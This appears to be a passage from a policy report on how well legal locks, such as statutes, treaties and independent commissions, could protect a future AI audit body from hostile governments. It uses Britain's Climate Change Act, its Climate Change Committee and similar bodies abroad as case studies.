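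An AI commission could make the same argument about time inconsistency, but it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for founding-era parallels when it considers other officials, and calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. A later Court could resolve that tension as easily by ending the exception as by widening it.

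### What the ruling means for an AI commission

Suppose Congress created a five-member commission with seven-year terms and the power to write audit standards, fine frontier developers and sue them. After Slaughter, the president could dismiss any member at any time for any reason. If the statute had a clause against dismissal, the Court would probably strike out only that clause, as it usually has in the past, and the commission would keep its powers but lose its independence. Any strong powers Congress gave the commission over AI companies would therefore also go to every later president. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurring opinion that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back.

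Congress still has some ways to slow a president down. The Senate must confirm new commissioners. Congress could also require a quorum or more than a bare majority for the commission to act. As the Congressional Research Service explains, most such commissions give the president's party one more seat than the other party, so a supermajority rule would force the majority to win over at least one member of the minority.

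These devices can backfire. If the statute required four votes out of five seats, a president who wanted no audits could dismiss two members and leave the commission unable to act. Something like this happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. Such paralysis would end the audits if the commission had to vote before each one could begin, but would leave them in force if companies needed its approval before a release or its vote to be excused from an audit.

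A body that only monitors the government is legally safer. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he distinguished lawsuits from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that serve Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves for fifteen years, and the president cannot dismiss him. Congress could have a similar office report on whether the president was keeping AI safety commitments.

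It is less clear whether that office could also inspect companies. Roberts elsewhere described investigative powers as executive, and an office that could demand a developer's files would be acting against a private party. It would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it reported only to Congress and left penalties to another body. States could also create an auditor, because Article II governs only the federal executive. A commission under California or New York law would depend on that state's constitution.

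### How strong each lock is

The available locks differ in who can open them and how many votes that takes. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Lock | Who can undo it | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order or ministerial decision | The president or a minister | None |
| Treaty | Usually the president or ministers | Usually none |
| Ordinary statute, Britain | Parliament | Simple majority in the Commons; the Lords can delay most bills for about a year |
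| Ordinary statute, United States | Congress and the president | Majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses against a veto; usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate |
| Statute with duties that courts can enforce | The same legislature | The same votes, but the government must comply until then |
| EU law | The EU's institutions | A Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament, and 15 of 27 governments representing 65 per cent of the population |
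| United States Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states |

Treaties rank low on this list because they are easy to leave. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is harder to get than a statute. But George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump took it out of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1889. British ministers can leave most treaties without a vote in Parliament too, unless leaving would change domestic law. Governments keep to treaties mainly because of how other countries would react if they didn't, and for an AI agreement between rival powers that could be a strong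 deterrent or none at all.

Adding enforceable duties to an ordinary statute requires no extra votes, so it is the best-value option on the list. A judge can enforce almost nothing in a law that asks ministers to "have regard to" AI safety, but can order them to act if the law requires them to publish a plan by a fixed date and respond to an independent report within six months, as campaigners who challenged Britain's climate plans in court have found. In the worked example, this raises c, the cost of breach, and does not change r. The duty also needs someone who can sue to enforce it. British courts accept claims from campaign groups fairly readily, but an American court requires a concrete injury, and few people could show one from a late report on AI.

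EU law binds a member state's government more tightly than any domestic law because the national parliament cannot repeal it. Companies and citizens can therefore expect the EU AI Act to survive a change of government in Paris or Berlin. The EU can still amend the act, and a country can leave the EU, as Britain did after 52 per cent of voters backed leaving in a referendum.

Britain has no written constitution in which to put an AI law. The United States does, but amending it is so hard that it is barely an option. An amendment can also be repealed. Prohibition was added to the Constitution in 1919 and repealed in 1933, after enough voters in enough states had changed their minds about alcohol.

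## How does Britain's Climate Change Act hold governments to targets?

The *Climate Change Act 2008* is an ordinary statute that gives British ministers duties courts can enforce. The Climate Change Committee (CCC) tells Parliament every year whether ministers are on course to meet their targets.

The Act's main duty requires the secretary of state responsible for climate policy to ensure that Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. Net emissions are what the country releases minus what it removes from the air, for instance by planting trees, so a cut of 100 per cent, usually called net zero, still allows emissions that removals cancel out. The Act originally required a cut of 80 per cent. Theresa May's government raised the figure in 2019 by *order*, a short piece of legislation that a minister drafts and Parliament approves without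 passing a new act. A minister can change the target this way only after significant developments, for example in climate science, and must publish reasons for any departure from the CCC's advice. A government that simply found the target too expensive would have to pass a new act to change it.

### Setting a budget twelve years ahead

The Act requires a carbon budget, a legal cap on emissions, for every five-year period up to 2050. A minister who expects to leave office in 2029 would feel little pressure from a 2050 target alone. A five-year cap can accommodate a cold winter or a breakdown at a nuclear power station, which a yearly cap might not. It also limits the country's total emissions over the period, and warming depends on that total.

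Ministers must set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before it begins. At least two general elections fall in that gap, so the ministers who choose a budget will often be out of office when it takes effect. The long notice gives companies and later governments time to prepare. It also makes strict caps easier to promise, because a minister who sets one for 2038 leaves most of the unpopular decisions to later ministers.

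The seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, had to be law by 30 June 2026. The process began in February 2025, when the CCC advised that emissions should be 87 per cent below 1990 levels by 2040. The Act requires ministers to consider factors including climate science, the available technology, the economy, the public finances and the effect on households that struggle to pay for heating. They must also consider the committee's advice, and Averchenkova (2026), in *National climate advisory bodies*, counts Britain among the countries where the government must give reasons for not following it. But the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a think tank, points out that ministers can set a budget higher or lower than the committee recommends.

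The government also asked the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, to examine the advice. According to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*, the MPs warned in March 2026 that airport expansion and a planned charge per mile for electric cars made net zero look like a "conditional ambition". They also thought the public might withdraw its consent if the costs came before the benefits and fell unevenly.

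On 2 June Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, laid a draft order before Parliament to set the cap at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The cap averages 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what Britain emitted in 2025. It matched the CCC's advice, so Miliband did not have to justify a different figure. His main reason for the level was that using less oil and gas would protect households from price shocks like the one that followed the war in Iran. The government put the economic benefits at £865 billion (Evans, *Q&A*, 2026).

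Both Houses then had to approve the order, which they could reject but not amend. ECIU notes that the sixth budget never had a full debate in the Commons, because a small committee of MPs dealt with it. The seventh did get a full debate, and the Commons passed it comfortably over Conservative and Reform UK opposition (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). It became law on 24 June (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026), six days before the deadline.

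### From the cap to a plan

Section 13 of the Act requires the secretary of state to prepare policies that he or she "considers will enable" the government to meet the carbon budgets, and section 14 requires a report to Parliament setting them out. The Act does not specify the policies. The CCC expects the seventh budget to require heat pumps instead of new gas boilers, electric cars and vans, and less meat and dairy in people's diets, but ministers could choose other policies if they thought those would meet the budget.

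The section 14 report is due as soon as reasonably practicable after Parliament sets the budget. The government had not yet published the plan for the seventh budget when it updated its guidance *Carbon Budgets* in mid-July 2026. Parliament had therefore voted for an 87 per cent cut without a full plan for achieving it.

Each year the CCC must report to Parliament and the devolved legislatures on what progress the country has made, what more it needs to do, and whether it is likely to meet the 2050 target and the budgets already set, including those for periods that have not yet begun. Under Part 2 of the Act, the secretary of state must respond to the committee's points by 15 October of the same year, but can extend the deadline by order. Ministers also publish yearly emissions figures and, after each budget period ends, a final statement of whether they met the budget. For the seventh budget,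 that statement will be due in May 2044, nineteen years after the CCC gave its advice.

### The committee

The CCC's members are experts and do not represent industries or parties. In June 2026 there were nine, three of them new. The chair, Nigel Topping, had been the British government's climate champion for the United Nations summit in Glasgow, and most of the others were academics who study energy, climate science or economics. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes an appointment process in which the prime minister names the chair for five years and a secretary of state names the members, although the chair leads the search for them.

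Ministers can weaken the committee by leaving its posts empty. After Lord Deben, a former Conservative environment secretary, announced that he would step down as chair, the government went almost two years without appointing a permanent successor. In 2024, Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg, researchers at the London School of Economics, urged the new Labour government to treat the vacancy as a priority.

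The committee is also very small for its job. In 2018 it had about 30 staff and an average budget of £3.7 million a year, paid by the British government and the devolved administrations. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan wrote that it did not control its own budget and that recent cuts might damage its work. In her 2026 paper, however, Averchenkova writes that the funding is protected by statute and cannot be changed without parliamentary scrutiny. The earlier description fits the Act better, because the Act allows governments to make grants to the committee but does not fix an amount. A hostile minister could therefore reduce the grant without amending the Act.

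Ministers can direct how the committee does its work, but not the content of its advice or reports. The committee cannot direct ministers. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) recounts that David Cameron, as leader of the opposition, wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, much as a central bank sets interest rates. The then Labour government kept that decision for ministers and Parliament.

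The CCC checks the government rather than companies. It cannot enter a company's premises, demand its records or fine it. It relies on national statistics, its own modelling and indicators such as the number of heat pumps households install. Separate environmental regulators check the emissions of individual power stations and factories. The CCC has therefore never had to obtain information that a company wanted to keep secret, as an auditor of frontier AI developers would have to.

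### Enforcement without a penalty

The Act sets no fine or other punishment for missing a carbon budget. A government that exceeds one must report to Parliament on how it will make up the difference in later periods. It can borrow up to 1 per cent of the next budget, or carry forward any unused part of the last one. A government can change a budget that Parliament has set only if the circumstances behind the original decision have changed significantly, and it needs the CCC's advice and another vote to do so.

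Enforcement therefore depends on publicity and judicial review. In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan wrote in 2018 that the CCC relied on the embarrassment its reports could cause and on the threat of judicial review. They warned that ministers who kept overlooking its advice risked being taken to court.

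Campaigners sued over the duty to prepare a plan, which applies straight away, instead of waiting for a missed carbon budget. The final statement on each budget comes about seventeen months after its five-year period ends, by which time the emissions have already happened and the ministers responsible may have retired.

The first case concerned the net zero strategy that Boris Johnson's government published in October 2021, which included its plan for the sixth budget. Friends of the Earth, the environmental law charity ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged it, and in July 2022 the High Court ruled it unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the necessary cuts. But they had not told the minister who approved the strategy how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the package would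 work or how to make up the shortfall. This breached section 13. The published strategy also left out the figures that Parliament and the public needed to assess it, which breached section 14. The judge ordered the government to produce a new report by the end of March 2023.

It did so a day before the deadline, and the same groups sued again. In May 2024 the High Court found the second plan unlawful too. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary who approved it, had assumed that every policy would deliver its full savings, although the information he had did not justify this. He had also applied the wrong test to the requirement that the policies contribute to sustainable development. The court gave the government a year to produce a third plan and later extended the deadline to October 2025 because of the 2024 general election. The Labour government published the third plan that month.

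These rulings made it harder for ministers to adopt a plan without knowing whether it would work. Chan and colleagues note that both judgments took the CCC's views into account, even though ministers were free to ignore its recommendations. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the CCC and the courts together gave ministers a stronger reason to avoid a breach.

The courts did not make the policies stronger, though. The phrase "considers will enable" leaves the judgement to the secretary of state, and judges ask only whether the minister had the right information and applied the right test. A minister who understands the risks in a weak plan and still believes it will work has a good chance of winning. The third plan, published four years after the first, projected slower cuts from road transport and buildings than the second. The CCC attributed this partly to slow progress in earlier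 years and partly to lower ambition. A government that is more honest about what its plan can achieve may well set a less ambitious one, and the court had no power to prevent that.

### Did the Act reduce emissions?

Governments met all three carbon budgets that have ended, according to official figures in *Carbon Budgets*. The table also gives the CCC's view of the next three.

| Budget | Limit (million tonnes) | Cut from 1990 | Result or outlook in mid-2026 |
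|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–12 | 3,018 | 23% | Met, 1% below the limit |
| Second, 2013–17 | 2,782 | 30% | Met, 14% below the limit |
| Third, 2018–22 | 2,544 | 38% | Met, 15% below the limit |
| Fourth, 2023–27 | 1,950 | 51% | Well on track |
| Fifth, 2028–32 | 1,725 | 57% | Credible policies exist |
| Sixth, 2033–37 | 965 | 76% | Credible or fairly credible plans for about three-fifths of the cuts |
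| Seventh, 2038–42 | 535 | 87% | Delivery plan still to come |

The government's figures do not show how much of this was due to policy. Ministers set the first three budgets in 2009, before anyone knew how long the financial crisis would hold back the economy, and a weaker economy uses less fuel. The third period included the pandemic, when people flew and drove much less. In 2019 the CCC advised ministers not to carry forward the second budget's large surplus, because it attributed most of that surplus to the recession and accounting changes.

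Some of the accounting was generous. For power stations and heavy industry, the official account in the first two periods used Britain's share of the European Union's emissions cap instead of the sites' actual emissions. The budgets also leave out emissions from making imported goods. If a British steelworks closes and its customers buy foreign steel instead, the closure counts as a cut. Industrial emissions fell in 2025 largely because the blast furnaces at Port Talbot in Wales had shut the year before, although an electric furnace will replace them. Ministers did not pay for cuts abroad and count them at home. In the Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), a minister said that domestic action alone had delivered every budget to date.

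The best evidence that policy reduced emissions comes from electricity. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) attributes almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008 to electricity supply, where wind and solar power grew and emissions from coal reached zero in 2025. A recession could not have caused these changes. Governments supported renewable power with long-term contracts introduced by a 2013 reform of the electricity market, and Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan describe the Committee as instrumental in bringing about that reform. They also observe that emissions relative to the size of the economy were falling well before 2008 but fell faster afterwards. Climate policy seems to have made a large difference, but the Act's own share of that is uncertain because what would have happened without it is unknown.

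The next stage will be harder, according to the CCC's 2026 report. Britain's emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level, but they had fallen by only 1.8 per cent in a year, and road transport emissions had risen. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, Britain pledged to cut emissions by at least 68 per cent by 2030. The committee found credible plans for 44 per cent of the necessary cuts and plans with some risks for another 15 per cent. The remaining two-fifths or so depended on plans with significant risks, on inadequate plans or on policies that did not yet exist. To keep the pledge within reach, emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast.

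The pledge is not a target under the Act, so missing it would not breach a carbon budget. The legal budgets for those years are looser. Parliament approved the fourth and fifth when the 2050 target was still an 80 per cent cut, and ministers have not tightened them since. The CCC explains that a government could meet both and still be off course for net zero, so it has to cut emissions by more than they require. Setting budgets years ahead makes the system predictable, but it also left these two out of date. A campaigner who thinks emissions are falling too slowly has a weak case in court until the much stricter sixth budget, and the CCC's assessment of that budget is mixed. The government expects 17 per cent of its cuts in 2031 to 2037 to come from engineered removals, which are industrial methods of taking carbon dioxide out of the air, but it has given little detail on how to build them.

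### How far governments listen to the committee

Ministers have accepted the CCC's advice on targets much more consistently than its advice on policies. The Institute for Government's *Committee on Climate Change* found in 2023 that governments had always accepted the committee's advice on carbon budgets, and Miliband did so again in 2026. Averchenkova and colleagues add that governments had not always followed that advice exactly. They also found that the government's replies to the recommendations in the CCC's yearly progress reports were often non-committal, and that ministers had overlooked important advice on heating buildings and on capturing carbon dioxide from industry. Majone's account of short-termism would predict this difference between targets and policies.

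To study the committee's influence in Parliament, the same researchers examined mentions of it in debates during its first ten years. Chan and colleagues report more than 850 interventions by members of the two Houses between December 2008 and May 2018. The committee came up in debates on 21 government bills, including bills on housing, water and aviation as well as energy. The researchers then looked more closely at debates on the first five carbon budgets, a 2015–16 energy bill, and flood defences between 2014 and 2016. Opposition politicians cited the committee especially often, usually to demand more action from the government or to hold it to account.

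In a companion survey about the Act by Fankhauser and colleagues, experts on different sides of the debate said they used the CCC's analysis and trusted it more than they might trust figures from the government or campaigners. That trust is valuable to a body whose only power is to publish. But Fankhauser had been a member of the committee, as the 2018 report discloses, and the researchers did not claim to have made a systematic review. A count of mentions also shows only that politicians found the committee useful in an argument, not that it changed a decision. The electricity reform is stronger evidence that it did, but it is a single case.

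Other countries have copied the design. Chan and colleagues found that 18 of the 26 national framework climate laws that contained net zero targets in 2024 either set up an expert advisory body or gave the government power to create one. Chan and colleagues also interviewed 73 experts about the laws in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. In Ireland and New Zealand, the advisory bodies had made it easier to discuss emissions from farming, which governments found too sensitive to raise themselves.

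The duty to reply appears to matter a lot. Germany's council of climate experts does rigorous work, but Averchenkova reports that it has limited influence because the government has no legal duty to respond. Denmark goes further than Britain. When its climate council finds that planned policies will miss a target, Danish ministers must show how they will fill the gap, whereas British ministers only have to answer the points in the committee's report.

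## Has cross-party support for such bodies survived changes of government?

In Britain, cross-party support for the Climate Change Act survived every change of government from 2008 to 2024. It ended in 2025, when the Conservatives, then in opposition, promised to repeal the Act and abolish the Climate Change Committee (CCC). No party has yet been in power while seeking to abolish the committee. In Australia, New Zealand, Hungary and Israel, politicians with the power to act turned against comparable bodies, and in most cases left a weaker body in place.

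### Agreement from 2005 to 2024

The Climate Change Act grew out of a private member's bill that a Labour, a Conservative and a Liberal Democrat politician introduced together in April 2005. Tony Blair's Labour government published its own draft bill in 2007. The Conservative among the three, John Gummer, now Lord Deben, credits his own party with the Act in an email quoted by Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics. Deben says the Conservatives' environment spokesman prepared a bill with Friends of the Earth and signed up the other opposition parties. He says a group then showed Gordon Brown that it had enough Labour MPs to pass the bill without the government. The Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Deben later chaired the Climate Change Committee and has an obvious interest in this version, but the vote supports his account of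 cross-party backing.

The main opposition party wanted the law at least as much as the government did, so the Act did not fit the insulation that Terry Moe described, in which a party protects its policy from the other side.

The Conservatives came to power in 2010, in coalition with the Liberal Democrats. In 2011 George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, resisted the CCC's advice on the fourth carbon budget because he thought it would put British industry at a disadvantage. David Cameron accepted the advice but promised a review, which left the budget unchanged in 2014. After winning a majority in 2015, the Conservatives ended subsidies for new onshore wind farms, dropped a plan for zero-carbon homes and cancelled a £1 billion competition to capture carbon dioxide from power stations. They could abandon unpopular policies like these without changing the Act, and in 2016 they still accepted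 the CCC's advice on the fifth budget.

Cross-party support peaked in June 2019, when Theresa May, in her last weeks as prime minister, raised the 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero. The Commons approved the order without a vote. A speaker in the debate in Westminster Brief's *State of Climate and Nature* recalled that Labour and other parties had supported her. Four years later, Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and relaxed the plans for replacing gas boilers. He said he still supported the 2050 target, and the Climate Change Act was unchanged when Labour won the 2024 election.

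### Why the Conservatives changed their minds

Kemi Badenoch became Conservative leader after that defeat. As a junior Treasury minister, she had promoted Boris Johnson's climate plan in the Commons, including its aim of 600,000 heat pump installations a year by 2028. In early 2025 she dropped the party's support for net zero by 2050, and on 2 October she promised to repeal the whole Act. The party's accompanying briefing, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), promised to replace the Act with an energy strategy that put cheap energy first. Britain would stay in the Paris Agreement, which does not require legally binding domestic targets.

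Cost was the party's main argument. The briefing blamed the Act for rising bills and said British industry paid the highest energy prices in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Andrew Bowie, one of the party's energy spokesmen, had told the Commons that reaching net zero would cost £319 billion over fifteen years. Ward replied that Bowie had apparently added up the CCC's yearly estimates only up to 2040, just before fuel savings were due to exceed the yearly costs. The CCC estimated the net cost to 2050 at £108 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, working from the same plan, put it at £116 billion, or about £4.5 billion a year.

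Both sides' figures can be right, because they cover different periods. The plan is expensive for about fifteen years and then starts to pay for itself, although its supporters have only forecasts for the later period. Majone's account of short-termism would predict trouble for a policy with this timing. Most of the politicians who agreed to the plan in 2008 did not have to impose its costs.

The party also argued that the Act moved decisions from elected politicians to an unelected committee that was not accountable for energy prices. That overstates the committee's power, since it only advises, although a minister who rejects its advice may have to defend the decision in court.

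The briefing's examples of court cases were weaker. It criticised legal challenges to the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and a programme of new roads, but the challengers eventually lost all three. The two High Court rulings against the government's climate plans, which embarrassed Conservative ministers, would have been the strongest examples for its case.

The briefing's best argument was that the Act rewards closing British factories, because carbon budgets leave out emissions from making imported goods. A government could address this by counting those emissions, without repealing the Act. The briefing also said that the rest of the world had not followed Britain's example. Ward pointed out that emissions had fallen by 45 per cent since 1990 in Germany and 29 per cent in France, though by only 5 per cent in the United States.

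### The replies from May and others

May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake", as Millie Cooke reported in *Tories at war over Badenoch’s plan to axe Climate Change Act*. She thought businesses would invest in clean technology only if they trusted governments to keep to the same policy. Alok Sharma, formerly Johnson's business secretary, credited the party's consistent support for net zero with attracting tens of billions of pounds of private investment. Both were making the credibility argument for binding a government. Both left the Commons in 2024 and now sit in the Lords.

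Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the United Nations climate summit in Brazil that Britain's cross-party consensus "is gone" (Starmer (2025), in *Prime Minister's speech at the United Nations COP30 summit*). A group of 124 MPs and peers asked Badenoch to reconsider. Their appeal would have carried more weight with Conservative signatories, but Holder, in *'We urge you to think again'*, lists only Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and Scottish National Party members.

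Reform UK, which is to the right of the Conservatives, had already promised to scrap net zero. In their briefing, the Conservatives responded to the charge that they were moving right to compete. They said their "reset" had begun in government, before Reform's revival. Sunak's delays in 2023 partly support this, but he kept the Act, and the Conservatives promised to repeal it when Reform was taking their voters. When two parties that alternate in power keep a truce, as in de Figueiredo's model, a new party has a chance to win votes by attacking it.

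### The votes of June 2026

The seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, was the first that Parliament considered after the Conservatives changed their policy. The House of Lords debated it on 23 June. Lord Moynihan, a Conservative, proposed adding a statement of regret that the budget would raise energy prices, require fewer livestock and send emissions abroad. Peers agreed to the statement by 61 votes to 60, according to UK Parliament's voting list. The statement did not stop the budget from becoming law.

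Lord Deben was the only Conservative who voted against the statement. Neither May nor Sharma took part. Lord Lilley, one of the few MPs who had opposed the Act in 2008, now voted with almost all the Conservative peers present.

The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 votes to 93. The division list in TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) gives the party split:

| Party | For | Against |
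|---|---|---|
| Labour | 264 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 50 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 0 |
| Scottish National Party | 3 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 6 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 0 | 1 |
| Independents | 3 | 1 |

The budget still had cross-party support, in that five parties voted for it, but neither party of the right gave it a single vote. A law's survival depends on support from the parties likely to replace the government. Five years earlier, the sixth budget had passed without a full debate. The 2026 result also depended heavily on who held the seats, since Labour's 264 votes would have been enough on their own.

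### The position at the end of 2026

In July Badenoch said that she was vetting 2,000 prospective Conservative candidates, including former MPs, and that nobody who still believed in net zero targets would be allowed to stand (Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026)). This could matter more than the vote on the budget, because a future Conservative government with a small majority could lose a repeal bill if a few of its own MPs rebelled, and the vetting makes such MPs less likely to be elected.

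Two Conservative MPs also tried to start a repeal in Parliament. Sir Christopher Chope, who had also opposed the Act in 2008, introduced a *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which had completed only its first, formal stage by 23 June. Bowie was due to ask the Commons on 2 September for permission to introduce his own bill (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Under the ten minute rule, a backbencher makes a ten-minute speech and the House may vote, but the bill rarely becomes law.

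The party dropped Bowie's motion the night before, according to the Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*. She suggested that the reason might have been procedural, because Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary and the slot is for backbenchers, or that the party might have had second thoughts about the policy. The procedural explanation is more likely. A month later, at their annual conference, the Conservatives promised to scrap net zero rules for new homes and to abolish two more public bodies, the Environment Agency and Natural England, and move their work into a ministry (LBC's *Tories plan ‘bonfire’ of red tape in bid to speed up development* (2026)).

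Reform's plans are as hostile but less detailed. Richard Tice, its deputy leader, said in November that abandoning net zero would save tens of billions of pounds a year. Around the start of December, Robert Jenrick, a former Conservative minister and now Reform's economy spokesman, listed "the net-zero order" among 25 EU laws that the party would repeal immediately if it took office (Lynch, in *Reform vows to scrap 25 EU laws*). He may have meant Theresa May's 2019 order, though that was never an EU law.

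Labour still supports the Act. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, recommitted Britain to the 2050 target at the UN summit in Turkey in November, but conceded that the old consensus on climate action had broken down (LondonLovesBusiness' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’*). His policies at home are more cautious. The Week's *Are Burnham’s climate credentials up to scratch?* describes his decision to allow drilling at the Jackdaw gas field and budget cuts to home insulation and carbon capture. The same month, the ESNZ Committee, the cross-party committee of MPs that scrutinises energy policy, criticised the government for failing to act on the CCC's recommendations about adapting to a hotter climate.

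The Act and the CCC are still intact eighteen years and seven changes of prime minister after Parliament created them. The next general election, due by August 2029, could produce the first government that wants to abolish both.

### What happened to similar promises elsewhere

Other governments have faced that choice. The table compares the British case with seven others. Two of them, on child poverty and foreign aid, mainly concern a legal target, and the rest concern a body.

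| Body or target | Founding law and vote | First hostile or unwilling government | What it did | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Act and CCC | 2008; 463 to 3 | None yet | Nothing yet | Both |
| Australia's Climate Change Authority | 2011; 74 to 72 | Liberal–National coalition, 2013 | Tried to abolish it, then ran it down | A much smaller authority, which Labor revived |
| New Zealand's Climate Change Commission | 2019; every party except ACT | National-led coalition, 2023 | Rejected its advice and moved to narrow its role | The commission, with fewer tasks |
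| UK child poverty targets | 2010; cross-party support | Conservatives, 2015 | Repealed the targets in 2016 | Yearly figures, and a commission with a new subject |
| UK aid target of 0.7 per cent | 2015; 164 to 6 at second reading | Conservatives, 2020 | Cut aid to 0.5 per cent | The act |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001; act of the Knesset | The Knesset elected in 2006 | Appointed no successor; repeal followed in 2010 | Nothing |
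| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | 2007; act of parliament | Fidesz, 2010 | Merged the office into another in 2012 | A deputy with fewer powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | 2015; act of the Welsh Assembly | None in its first ten years | Nothing | The commissioner |

Australia provides the most useful comparison, because the same government tried to abolish two climate bodies at once. The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, was not established by statute, and Tony Abbott's government closed it in September 2013, in its first week in office. The Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, was established by an act of parliament, so Abbott needed both houses to approve its abolition. He never won the Senate's approval. Clive Palmer, a mining businessman whose small party held crucial seats there, helped Abbott repeal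 the carbon tax but refused to support abolishing the Authority.

The government then weakened the Authority by other means. It lost most of its staff, and its chair resigned in 2015. In 2016 two of its members publicly dissented from a report they thought was too weak. By then the Authority had little influence, but it still existed, so the Labor government elected in 2022 could give it more money and a legal role in advising on new targets instead of creating a new body. In 2024 Labor appointed Matt Kean, a former Liberal state treasurer, to chair the Authority. This did not restore agreement between the parties, and in late 2025 the Liberals and their National partners both abandoned the goal of net zero by 2050.

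New Zealand copied the British model, including carbon budgets and an independent commission, and the vote for its law was nearly as lopsided. ACT, the only party that opposed the law, had one MP in 2019. Four years later it campaigned to abolish the commission and joined the governing coalition. The coalition kept the commission but did not follow its advice on the hardest question, methane. Farming produces about half of New Zealand's emissions, much of it methane from cattle and sheep. In December 2024 the commission recommended a stricter methane target for 2050. In October 2025 the government announced that it would instead loosen the target, from a cut of 24 to 47 per cent below the 2017 level to a cut of 14 to 24 per cent. The next month it announced that the commission would stop advising on the government's plans for reducing emissions but would still monitor progress.

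Britain's *Child Poverty Act 2010* provided for a commission and set fixed targets, like the Climate Change Act. Labour passed it weeks before losing power. One target was that by 2020 fewer than a tenth of children would live in households with less than 60 per cent of the typical income. The Conservatives had supported the bill, but in 2016, when most of the targets were likely to be missed, they repealed the targets. They argued that an income target rewarded ministers for moving families from just below the poverty line to just above it and did nothing about the causes of poverty. The House of Lords forced the government to keep publishing the poverty figures. The commission that had monitored child poverty became the Social Mobility Commission. Labour's child poverty strategy of December 2025 did not bring back legal targets.

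Governments of both main parties have missed Britain's legal target for foreign aid without having to repeal it. An act of 2015 requires Britain to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, but a minister who misses the target need only explain why to Parliament, and the act rules out any other enforcement, including by the courts. After the pandemic damaged the public finances, the Conservative government cut aid to 0.5 per cent from 2021. All five living former prime ministers opposed the cut, but the Commons endorsed it by 333 votes to 298. In 2025 Starmer's Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3 per cent by 2027, to pay for defence.

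Israel and Hungary made a vaguer promise, to protect the interests of future generations, and each gave the job to a commissioner. Israel's commissioner could examine bills in the Knesset, demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote. Some members thought this interfered too much with their work. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, nobody appointed a second, and the Knesset repealed the law creating the post in 2010. Hungary's commissioner investigated complaints about the environment and could go to court. After Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it wrote a new constitution and merged the office into that of a general human rights commissioner. A deputy still handles the interests of future generations but relies on the commissioner to exercise the main powers.

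The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions and can review how they work. The office has lasted through several first ministers, but Labour, which created it, led every Welsh government in the office's first ten years. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that the design would withstand a hostile government.

### Which explanation fits

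The cases in the table are famous mostly because something went wrong, and bodies that carry on quietly attract less attention, so the table cannot show how often such bodies survive. All the bodies in it monitor or advise governments, which makes them weak evidence about what would happen to a body that inspected companies. The cases can still rule out some simple explanations.

A large founding majority does not guarantee survival. Near-unanimous votes did not protect the aid target or New Zealand's methane target, while the Australian body whose founding law passed by two votes still exists. A near-unanimous vote may even suggest that the law required very little of anyone at the time. In 2008, MPs could support a distant emissions target without requiring any household to replace its boiler.

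The cost to voters better explains whether support lasted. British emissions fell for years mainly because power stations changed, which most people hardly noticed. The next cuts must come from heating, cars and food, and party agreement ended as those decisions came closer and energy became more expensive. The Environmental Audit Committee's warning about public consent, reported by Business News Wales, reflected this problem. In New Zealand the cost would have fallen on farmers. Meeting the child poverty targets would have required much higher spending on benefits.

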